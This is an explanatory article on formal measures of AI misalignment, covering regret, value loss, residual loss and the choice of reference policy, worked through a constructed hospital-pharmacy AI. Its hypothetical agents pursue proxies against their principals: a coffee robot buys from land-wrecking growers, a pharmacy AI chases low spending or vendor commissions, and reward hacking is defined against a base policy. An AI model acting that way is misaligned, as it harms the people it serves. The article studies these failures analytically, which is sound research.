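# Measuring how misaligned an AI agent is: value loss, regret and distance between policies

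## Principals, agents, policies and value

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy have proposed formal measures of how severe this mismatch is. Some measure how much people lose when the system decides for them. Others measure the distance between two objectives, or between two ways of behaving, and a few score whole populations whose members want different things. The measures share a small vocabulary, most of it older than AI safety.

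### Principal, agent and proxy

Economists call someone who hands over a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. An investor is the principal of a financial adviser, and a patient is the principal of a doctor. The two rarely want exactly the same thing, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that misalignment between them is a core subject of economics. In AI, the agent is a program, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines the principal as the user, designer or company on whose behalf the program acts.

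A *utility function* represents what the principal wants by assigning every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the principal likes better. If a designer could copy this function into the program, the alignment problem would be solved and only engineering would remain. But people care about too many things to list, some of those things are hard to measure, and designers make mistakes. So the program optimizes a *proxy objective*, a simpler function that stands in for the principal's own. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, sites that recommend videos often rank them by engagement, which software can count, while viewers also care whether a video is true and whether watching it was a good use of their time.

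Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a coffee-making robot whose owner writes down a metric for ranking drinks. The robot starts buying beans from black-market growers to free up money for fancy brewing equipment. These growers wreck the land, but the metric doesn't penalize that. The coffee gets slightly better and the metric goes up, but the owner is worse off because they care about the land. The robot has no access to the owner's true goal, so it isn't knowingly exploiting the gap between that goal and the metric.

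### Policies and their value

A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It describes what an agent would do, whatever its reasons. The *environment* is everything that determines what happens after the agent acts. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each possible outcome. The policy's expected utility is the average of the principal's utilities for these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

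*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. The policy "always open" is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 to her and "never open" is worth 0, so she should open the box.

Most AI agents face many choices in a row, where each one changes what the next will look like. The standard model of such a *sequential decision problem* is the Markov decision process, which has these parts:

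- a set of *states*, each describing the situation in enough detail to predict what can follow, and a probability for each state as the starting point;
- a set of *actions*;
- a transition rule, giving the probability of each next state once the agent has taken an action in the present one;
- a *reward* for each state and action, the amount of utility that the step contributes;
- a *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

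With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. For example, a reward of 10 at every step adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

The *principal value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows that policy and the principal's own reward function does the counting:

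$$V_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_P(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R_P$ is the principal's reward function, and the expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's chance events. Hadfield-Menell uses the same quantity but calls the reward at each step a utility. Replacing $R_P$ with the proxy's reward function gives the value of the same policy under the proxy, which may be high even when $V_P(\pi)$ is low.

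### A constructed example: the hospital pharmacy

Suppose an AI orders medicines for a hospital pharmacy. The state includes the stock on the shelves, its expiry dates, the patients on the wards and the suppliers' prices. The action is the day's order. Then deliveries arrive, patients use some of the stock, some of it expires, and the next day begins. The hospital is the principal, and its utility rises when patients get the right medicine on time and falls with waste and cost.

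| Ordering policy | Principal value $V_P$ |
|---|---|
| Best attainable policy | 100 |
| Present staff practice | 60 |
| The AI's policy | 20 |
| Ordering nothing | 0 |
| Worst attainable policy | −100 |

"Attainable" means possible for an agent with this hospital's budget and suppliers. The worst policy has lower value than ordering nothing because a buyer can do active harm, for instance by filling the shelves with the wrong strength of a drug.

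The AI's own objective is to keep spending low. This is a reasonable proxy, because the hospital does care about cost and its accounts record spending exactly. Ordering nothing would cost even less, so the AI's policy is not optimal even for that objective.

Utility has no natural zero or unit. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) restates the result from economics that two utility functions express the same preferences over gambles exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, which means multiplying by a positive number and then adding any constant. The hospital could multiply every entry in the table by ten and add seven without changing any of its choices. The relative sizes of the differences between entries would also stay the same. On any scale the hospital picks, the step from ordering nothing to staff practice is one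 and a half times the step from staff practice to the best policy.

*ARCANE* (2025), which describes a framework for aligning teams of AI agents, counts a proxy as functionally aligned if it ranks outputs in the same order as the principal's true utility. That is enough for an agent that simply picks the best item from a list, but not when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the hospital can choose between a certain utility of 60 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. The toss is worth 50 on average, so the hospital takes the 60. Squaring the numbers keeps their order, but the certain option then scores 3,600 and the toss averages 5,000, so an agent using the squared numbers would choose the toss.

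### Why "aligned or not" is too coarse

By any strict standard, the pharmacy AI is misaligned, because its goal is low spending and the hospital's goal is to treat its patients. But nearly every agent anyone has hired was also misaligned by such a standard, so calling the AI misaligned doesn't answer the hospital's practical questions.

An example in Herrmann and colleagues' paper illustrates the decision whether to deploy an agent. Alice can choose whether to open a box or let Bob choose for her. Bob first looks inside a different box, which rules out one of the possible contents of hers. His payoff is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal chance, and he opens her box when his own expected payoff is positive. If her box may contain −5, 3 or 8, Alice's expected payoff is 23/12 (about 1.92) when Bob chooses and 2 when she does, so she should keep the decision, but the difference is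 small.

In a variant the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice's average from opening is −12.50, so alone she leaves it shut and gets nothing. This time Bob cares about the square root of the amount won or lost, and he again peeks at another box. His choices earn her about 23 dollars on average, and she should delegate. Both Bobs have the wrong utility function, and a yes-or-no test of alignment would fail them both, yet only one of them is worth using. (The paper also charges Alice a fee of 50 dollars in this variant and still advises her to delegate, because its score credits Bob with losses avoided. In plain expected money the fee exceeds what Bob brings in. Even in a toy problem, the advice can turn on how one keeps score.)

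Something close to perfect alignment does matter when a principal must be willing to hand over every decision in a rich class without knowing which will come up. Herrmann and colleagues prove that such willingness is rational only if, on learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, the principal would come to share the agent's preferences between acts. Few agents would meet this condition, but not every principal needs to delegate so broadly. A hospital choosing an ordering system, for example, does not need to trust it with surgery.

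Comparing systems also requires degrees of misalignment, and developers already report them. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic described the model as its most aligned to date on an automated audit of behavior, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly on the same kind of audit.

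A single ranking can still mislead, because the word "aligned" doesn't distinguish how often a system misbehaves from how much harm its misbehavior does. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every dimension it could measure, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs.

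Measuring the degree of misalignment matters most to developers who are trying to improve a system. If new training raised the pharmacy AI from 20 to 45, the AI would still be misaligned, and a developer who knew only that it was misaligned could not tell that the training had helped.

### What one can compare

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about which thing they are trying to align. Measures of misalignment divide along similar lines. Some compare outcomes, meaning how much value the agent's policy delivers to the principal relative to another policy. When that other policy is the best one available, the shortfall is called regret. Other measures compare objectives, such as the hospital's utility function and the goal of low spending, which may conflict over situations that never arise. Policies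 can also be compared directly, either action by action or through the occupancy measure, a distribution over the situations each policy leads to over time. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) measures misalignment across a population, starting from the chance that two randomly drawn agents have conflicting goals in a problem area and weighting it by how much each of them cares about that area. These measures can disagree, since two agents with very different objectives can place identical orders all year, while a difference between two policies on one day in a thousand can matter a great deal if that day is important.

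### Whose utility, and how well anyone knows it

Measures that use a principal's utility as their standard make the substantial assumption that the principal has a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that describing people with a single number per outcome neglects values that may be incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange holds between them. It also rejects expected utility maximization as an ideal, arguing that a rational agent need not follow it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

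Some measures depend on this assumption more than others. A distance between objectives needs a definite objective for both the principal and the agent. $V_P(\pi)$ requires a utility function from the principal but only a policy from the agent, so it applies even to a system with no coherent goal. This matters for neural networks, whose preferences may be cyclic or change with context, as Herrmann and colleagues concede about their own framework.

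The measures can still be useful despite this criticism, but their results are conditional. If the table correctly describes the hospital's utility, the AI's policy is worth 20. A hospital is also made up of many people, and the finance office and the ward nurses would probably draw up different tables. The AI would then get two different scores for the same orders.

A principal may have a perfectly good utility function but be unable to state it, and outsiders cannot infer it from behavior alone. Hadfield-Menell points out that a program with unlimited data can learn the environment, such as how fast antibiotics run out in January or how often a supplier delivers late, but cannot learn people's goals without further assumptions about how those goals relate to what they do. In another version of his coffee robot example, the robot learns from its owner's daily choices. The owner usually orders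 something rich but keeps to a weekly calorie budget, so sometimes picks a lighter drink. The robot does not know about the budget, so it treats the light drinks as mistakes made before the first coffee of the day and starts serving only rich ones.

Anyone scoring the pharmacy AI faces the same problem. Past orders show what the staff bought, but not whether a run of small orders was due to caution about waste, a tight budget that month or a mistake. The 60 and the 20 in the table would both depend on the reason.

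## Value loss and regret

To say how much the pharmacy AI costs the hospital, one has to name the policy it falls short of. Call that the *reference policy*, π₀. The *value loss* of the AI's policy π is the difference in principal value between the two:

$$L(\pi;\pi_0)=V_P(\pi_0)-V_P(\pi)$$

The AI's loss is 60 − 20 = 40 relative to present staff practice and 0 − 20 = −20 relative to ordering nothing. The second loss is negative because the hospital is better off with this AI than with no deliveries. The relevant figure depends on the decision the hospital faces.

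*Regret* is value loss with the best policy in some stated set Π as the reference:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}V_P(\pi')-V_P(\pi)$$

If Π contains every attainable policy, the AI's regret is 100 − 20 = 80, and the current staff's is 40. If the hospital can choose only between the AI and its staff, the best policy in Π is worth 60, and the AI's regret drops to 40. Regret is never negative for a policy in Π, and it is zero only when no policy in Π would serve the principal better. Neither formula uses the AI's own objective.

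### Before and after the event

Principal value is an average over all possible outcomes, so these formulas evaluate a policy before the outcome is known. Afterwards, one can also measure how much better another choice would have done, given what happened. The two assessments differ for Alice's box, which holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance.

| | Box holds −5 | Box holds 3 | Box holds 8 | Average |
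|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from opening | −5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Payoff from leaving it shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight regret of opening | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Hindsight regret of leaving it shut | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11/3 |

Judged before the event, opening the box is the best policy and has zero regret. One time in three, Alice still loses 5 through bad luck.

Even the best policy has an average hindsight regret of 5/3, which is the average amount she would gain by looking inside the box beforehand. Measuring regret in hindsight adds the same 5/3 to each policy's average regret, so the gap between the two policies is still 2. The two kinds of regret therefore rank policies identically when averaged over many boxes, but hindsight regret on a single box can reverse the ranking.

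Most of the mathematics of regret comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a model of a gambler who repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, measure the gap between the player's winnings and those of the best single machine, and average it in two ways. *Expected regret* is the average gap from whichever machine turned out best in each run of play, while *pseudo-regret* is the average gap from the machine with the highest average payout.

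Suppose two machines each pay 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. Every way of playing is equally good, so pseudo-regret is zero. But over 100 rounds the luckier machine pays about 52.8 on average while the player collects 50, so the expected regret is about 2.8. After 10,000 rounds it is about 28. This regret is due entirely to chance, and it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, this is why no one can prove a better bound than the square root for expected regret, whereas good algorithms can hold pseudo-regret to logarithmic growth. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret when payouts are random, since it seems more natural to compete with the machine that has the highest expected payout than with the one that happened to pay the most.

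The same preference makes sense for judging agents, but a hospital observes deliveries and shortages, not expected values. If a factory fire leaves it without antibiotics in January, the hindsight regret may be enormous, and the hospital would need data from many winters, or a good model of the supply chain, to tell whether its ordering policy was bad or the year was unlucky.

### One decision and many

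Alice's regret for leaving one box shut is 2. If she gets a fresh box every day and never opens any, she loses 2 a day on average, and after T days her *cumulative regret* is 2T. For a repeated choice of this kind the general formula is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where μ* is the expected utility of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the action the agent took at step t.

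Cumulative regret is most useful for agents that learn while they act. Suppose deliveries from one supplier are worth 10 to the hospital on average and deliveries from another are worth 8, but the AI doesn't know which supplier is better. Every order from the worse supplier adds 2 to its cumulative regret, but it has to place some of those orders to find out. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyze a family of strategies for this problem. Before each order, the AI calculates the highest average value that each supplier could plausibly have, given its deliveries so far, and picks the supplier with the highest figure. A supplier with few deliveries gets a high figure, so the AI tries it. As its deliveries accumulate, the figure falls toward the supplier's true average, and orders from the worse supplier become rare. Cumulative pseudo-regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of orders.

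Theorists usually require only that cumulative regret be *sublinear*, meaning that $R_T/T$, the average regret per step, approaches zero as $T$ grows. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Algorithms with this guarantee are called "no-regret", although their total regret can keep growing.

The guarantee becomes less reliable when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no information about which is which. It can't learn by trial and error, because its first choice permanently determines its reward.

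How much regret an agent incurs in Hell depends on how regret is defined. Some researchers compare the agent with the reference policy only in the situations the agent itself reaches. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so the agent adds no regret once it is there, and it counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's results with those a human mentor would get from the same starting point, in the situations the mentor would reach. An agent in Hell then loses the difference between Heaven and Hell at every step, so its regret grows linearly, and a guarantee of sublinear regret rules out a fixed chance of falling into Hell. They prove that an agent can meet this stricter standard if it can ask the mentor for help, at a rate that falls to zero, and if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

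A long-run average barely reflects a disaster that happens only once. Suppose an order for the wrong strength of a drug kills a patient, and the hospital counts this as a loss of 10,000. If no further losses follow, the average loss per day approaches zero as the number of days grows, even though the patient died.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that anyone who relies on sublinear regret tacitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them, which gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. For example, an agent might run a 1% risk of catastrophe every day for 10,000 days, while a mentor runs none. If the payoffs are added, the agent's regret is 100, which seems low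 because it is only the square root of the number of days. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or less than one in 10⁴³.

The three therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret, and not just average regret, must approach zero. In general, no agent can guarantee this while asking for help less and less often. Their algorithm does guarantee it if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Both papers measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that meets either standard may still repeat the mentor's mistakes.

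Cumulative regret is also hard to interpret when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose the AI splits its orders between two suppliers and, at the recorded prices, buying everything from the cheaper one would have saved money. That supplier might well have raised its prices once it noticed that the hospital had stopped buying elsewhere. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call regret ambiguous in such cases, because the comparison uses payoffs that the alternative policy would not have received.

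### A score without a unit

The pharmacy AI's regret of 80 has no unit, and its size depends on the scale used for utility. The hospital's equivalent scale multiplies every utility by ten and then adds seven, so the regret on that scale is 1,007 − 207 = 800. The added seven cancels in the subtraction, but multiplying by ten makes the regret ten times as large.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. If a travel agent books Bangkok instead of Cardiff, the same booking causes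 a regret of 1/4 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

The usual repair is to divide by the distance between the best and the worst attainable values:

$$\mathrm{NReg}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}V_P(\pi')-V_P(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}V_P(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}V_P(\pi')}$$

For the pharmacy AI, this *normalized regret* is 80/(100 − (−100)) = 80/200 = 0.4. On the hospital's other scale it is 800/2,000, which is also 0.4. The travel agent scores 0.25 on either scale. A score of 0 means the best attainable policy and a score of 1 means the worst. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) scales regret by the same range when comparing reward functions. It multiplies the other side of the inequality by the range instead of dividing regret by it, because the range is zero when the principal is indifferent among all policies.

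The drawback of this repair is that the AI's score now depends on the worst attainable policy. Suppose the hospital installs a lock that blocks wrong-strength orders, so that the worst attainable policy is to order nothing, worth 0. The AI orders exactly what it ordered before, but its normalized regret doubles to 80/100 = 0.8. Now suppose instead that a dealer in counterfeit drugs opens nearby and the worst attainable policy falls to −700. The AI's score improves to 80/800 = 0.1, even though it never buys from the dealer. A developer could therefore make any system look good by testing it somewhere that allows extreme harm.

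Dividing by the range also doesn't make scores comparable between principals. According to the encyclopedia entry, two people can have the same preferences over every lottery even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and only from bad to quite bad for the other. An agent with a normalized regret of 0.4 for both could therefore harm the first person much more than the second.

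### Residual loss in economics

Economists had a version of value loss long before AI researchers did, and they often avoided the problem of units by measuring it in money. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) study what happens when a principal delegates decisions to an agent. The principal can spend money on *monitoring*, such as audits and budget limits, and the agent can spend money on *bonding*, or guarantees of good conduct. The agent's decisions will still nearly always differ from those that would be best for the principal. The *residual loss* is the dollar equivalent of what the principal loses from this difference. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss.

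Jensen and Meckling's main case is an owner who runs a company and sells part of it. As sole owner, he pays the full cost of every office luxury. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, a dollar's worth of luxury costs him only 95 cents. Suppose a thick carpet costs $1,000 and is worth $960 to him. He wouldn't buy it as sole owner, but he does as 95% owner, because his share of the cost is $950. Many such purchases reduce the value of the firm from V* to V′, and Jensen and Meckling use V* − V′ as the measure of residual loss. They also prove that if buyers of the shares anticipate this spending, they will pay correspondingly less, so the seller bears the whole decline himself.

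V* is the firm's value when a sole owner runs it with his own money. This is below the highest value the firm could have, because even a sole owner buys some luxuries when they are worth their full price to him.

Adding the three costs together changes what a principal should aim for. Suppose the hospital can check the AI's orders. A light check costs 10 and raises the value of the AI's policy from 20 to 50, while a strict check costs 60 and raises it to 90.

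| | Cost of checking | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Light check | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Strict check | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The hospital should choose the light check, even though the strict one leaves by far the smallest residual loss. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating agency costs as simple waste, because doing so compares the real world with one where agents comply for free. By the same reasoning, any economy that has to pay for iron ore would be inefficient.

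Contract theory is one way to explain where the loss comes from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but people can't write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. A reward function for an AI has gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible output to every possible input.

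In economics, a principal can sometimes get around the missing contract by selling the project to the agent. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps all the proceeds, so it has every reason to choose the most productive action. This works if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the equivalent for an AI would be to give the system the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

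### Is regret the same thing as misalignment?

Some researchers define alignment in terms of regret. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, the policy's value under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield judge an AI by its aims rather than its results, and call it misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned.

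Jensen and Meckling's definition of residual loss concerns results, since it refers to the agent's decisions and not to the reasons for them. Later summaries have blurred this distinction. The *agency costs* entry in TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories, attributes residual loss to a "divergence of interests" between principal and agent. That is a narrower idea, and residual loss and divergent interests can each occur without the other.

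An agent with the right aims can still have high regret. The AI that tries out two suppliers may share the hospital's utility function exactly, but it still loses 2 with every order from the worse supplier. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) describes regret as a measure of "the cost of not knowing the best arm", which is unrelated to what the player wants.

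Clumsiness also affects regret, and can lower it. The pharmacy AI's goal is low spending, so a perfectly competent version would order nothing. That policy is worth 0 to the hospital and has a regret of 100. The actual AI is bad at saving money, so its regret is only 80, and better planning would raise it. When researchers train an agent on a learned reward function and then score its behavior by the true one, a poor result may likewise come from the reward function or from the training, as Skalse and colleagues point out. *Principal Costs*, an article on corporate law, similarly distinguishes problems of competence from problems of conflict in the control of firms.

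Regret can also be small while the principal's and agent's aims stay far apart. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a principal who deals repeatedly with a self-interested agent. She can't see his actions or rewards, and he may lie about his private information. Their algorithm keeps her cumulative regret to roughly √T over T rounds, so her average regret approaches zero. The agent remains as selfish as he was at the start. Her average regret falls because she learns the best way to deal with him, and regret measures only how far she falls short of that.

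Brown and colleagues give the extreme case of a robot whose reward function is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal for it. The robot might happen to follow the human's favorite policy and so have zero regret, but the worst policy available would be just as good under its own reward function. For robots that act rationally on a reward function, they therefore use a stricter condition, which this robot fails, that every policy optimal for the robot must also be optimal for the human.

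A misaligned agent may still have zero regret. For example, a pharmacy AI's only goal might be to maximize the commissions its vendor collects from suppliers, in a market where the best order for the hospital always pays the most commission. Every policy that is optimal for the AI is then also optimal for the hospital, so its regret is zero. If a worse supplier enters the market and offers a larger commission, the AI's regret jumps even though its goal hasn't changed.

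## Choosing the policy to compare with

The pharmacy AI achieves 80 less value than the best attainable policy, 40 less than current staff practice, and 20 more than ordering nothing. Its orders are the same in all three comparisons. To judge the AI, the hospital has to decide who or what would otherwise order its medicines.

The choice of reference policy usually doesn't affect how two systems rank. If retraining raises the value of the AI's policy from 20 to 45, its value loss falls by 25 against any fixed reference, because the reference policy's value cancels in the subtraction. The choice does affect the sign of the loss and any percentage reduction. The same retraining removes 31% of the loss against the best attainable policy (from 80 to 55) but 62.5% of the loss against staff practice (from 40 to 15). A vendor would probably advertise the larger figure. Rankings also become unreliable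 if the reference depends on what the agent knows or has already done.

### The best policy, given what knowledge?

Suppose the hospital stocks two brands of an antibiotic, and the regulator will recall one of them next month. Buying only the brand that stays on sale is worth 100, and buying only the recalled one is worth −100. Buying half of each is worth 40 whichever brand is recalled, because the sickest patients still get treated.

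| Order | Regulator recalls A | Regulator recalls B | Average if each is 50% likely | Average if A's recall is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | −100 | 100 | 0 | −80 |
| Only B | 100 | −100 | 0 | 80 |
| Half of each | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The *optimum with full knowledge* is the policy with the highest principal value in the actual environment. If the regulator is going to recall A, that policy buys only B and is worth 100. A buyer who can't tell which brand will be recalled can do no better than buying half of each, and still has a regret of 60. For agents that learn, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* similarly defines regret as how much worse the agent does than one that fully believed the true hypothesis about the world from the start.

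An agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can still show a loss relative to this reference policy, simply because of ignorance. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, for example, one unlucky first choice makes such an agent's regret grow forever.

The optimal policy also has an advantage over a real agent in skill, not just in knowledge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who train a system by choosing between pairs of its behaviors. In its example, a quick route brings a car to a point where a perfect driver would continue safely to the goal, but a worse one would go over a cliff. The quick route is better if the car drives optimally from there, but people should prefer the slower route if the trained car would go over the cliff.

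A gentler reference is the *optimum given what the agent could know*. Let b(e) be the probability that the agent's evidence supports for each possible environment e, and let $V_P(\pi;e)$ be the principal value of a policy in that environment. The reference is then

$$\pi_b\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_e b(e)\,V_P(\pi;e)$$

If the AI has read inspection reports that make A's recall 90% likely, this policy buys only B and is worth 80 on average. An AI that has read the reports and still buys half of each loses 40.

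However, an AI that knows less is held to a lower standard. If it never opens the reports, it is compared with a policy worth only 40, so it can split its order evenly between the brands and show no loss. Counting research as one of the available actions fixes this. Suppose reading the reports reduces the value by 5, and they indicate the right brand nine times in ten. Reading them and buying the brand they indicate is then worth 80 − 5 = 75, so an AI that skips them and splits its order evenly loses 35.

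Someone still has to choose the starting probabilities. The usual guarantees for agents that learn by updating probabilities require the true environment to be among their initial hypotheses. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* observes that this is impossible in the real world, since a complete hypothesis would have to describe the computer the AI runs on. Two evaluators with different starting probabilities could therefore disagree about what a well-informed agent would have done without either being mistaken.

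A third possibility is the *optimum given what the principal believes*, which uses the same formula with the hospital's probabilities in place of b. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes this as the main formal criterion of alignment. Under this criterion, the AI should come close, in the long run, to the highest expected utility as calculated from the user's beliefs. She reasons that users can rely only on their own beliefs when deciding whether to run the AI. An AI whose beliefs happened to match the world perfectly would do very well, but the hospital couldn't tell it from an overconfident one.

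This need not penalise the AI for knowing more than the principal, because the hospital is judging a policy rather than a single purchase. Staff who haven't seen the reports think each recall equally likely, so by their beliefs buying only B is worth 0, which is 40 less than buying half of each. But the hospital may know that the AI reads reports which are right nine times in ten, and by that belief the policy of following the reports is worth 80. Kosoy similarly argues that someone who knows a chess move came from an exhaustive search has good reason to trust it without understanding it.

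The reference policy does go wrong when the principal is mistaken about the process. If the hospital wrongly thinks the reports are worthless, the policy that is best according to its beliefs will ignore them. People also change their minds in ways that no rule for weighing evidence explains. To address this, Kosoy proposes judging each of the AI's choices by the beliefs and preferences the user has at that moment.

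With any of these definitions, there may be several best policies. If two suppliers deliver identical goods at identical prices, "always use the northern one" and "always use the southern one" are both optimal. The evaluator's choice of reference doesn't affect regret, which is zero for both, but it does affect a measure that compares actions, because the two policies never place the same order. An evaluator can measure the distance to the nearest optimal policy or fix a rule for breaking ties. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, number all the possible distributions of outcomes and choose the optimal policy whose distribution comes first. That is enough for a proof, but an evaluator learns little about an agent from its distance to an arbitrarily chosen optimum. Ties under the proxy, however, can affect value loss, because two policies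 that spend equally little may treat patients very differently.

### What people do now

*Current human practice* is the policy of the people who do the job without the AI. It is the natural reference when deciding whether to adopt the AI. Marklund and colleagues, for example, start from the value of a power grid that people run without a coding agent.

Human practice changes, though, once people rely on the AI. Suppose that three years after the hospital installs the pharmacy AI, the hospital's buyers have retired or forgotten which suppliers deliver late. If staff took over again, their orders would be worth 15. The AI's policy is still worth 20, so compared with staff practice it has gone from a loss of 40 to a gain of 5, although its orders are no better than before.

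Both figures are correct, but for different decisions. To decide whether to switch the AI off tomorrow, the hospital should compare it with the 15 it would get without the AI. To judge whether adopting the AI was a mistake, the hospital should compare it with what the staff would be achieving by now had they kept the job, which may be 60 or more. If the hospital always updates its reference to current staff performance, it could lose 40 without the loss ever appearing in its figures.

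A *trusted base policy* avoids this drift. It is a fixed policy that people have watched for long enough to accept, such as last year's version of the AI. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a model of typical human driving as the base policy in a traffic simulator. They say a system is reward hacking, or doing well on its proxy at the expense of what its designers wanted, if it gets less true reward than the base policy.

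The weakness of a base policy is that it may only imitate the people the principal trusts. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that keeping an advanced agent statistically close to a base policy is not a reliable way to control it if the base policy only predicts what a trusted policy would do. Measuring value loss against such a base policy calls for similar caution. A program that predicts a careful pharmacist's orders may match them through years of ordinary weeks and then predict badly in an epidemic. An AI that does no worse than the program in the epidemic may still do worse than the pharmacist would.

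### Doing nothing

*Inaction*, which seems the simplest reference, has two meanings in the pharmacy. If the AI is in charge of ordering and orders nothing, the hospital gets 0. If the hospital never installs the AI, the staff place the orders and the hospital gets 60. The AI does 20 better than the first kind of inaction and 40 worse than the second.

Research on *side effects*, the unintended changes an agent causes while doing its task, has defined inaction in two ways. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagine a world in which nobody turned the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead use a policy that always takes a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

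Neither definition guarantees a safe reference for an agent that is already in control of something. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Starting the comparison from the moment the AI took over doesn't help if it took over from a human while the car was moving. Almost any driving is better than a crash, so we would learn very little about the AI from a gain over inaction. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a safe default for such tasks, but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

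### How baselines misfire

The side-effects literature is also the best source of evidence on what happens when a designer builds a reference into an agent's objective. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing the world:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline state*, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer uses d because nobody has written down the principal's full utility function.

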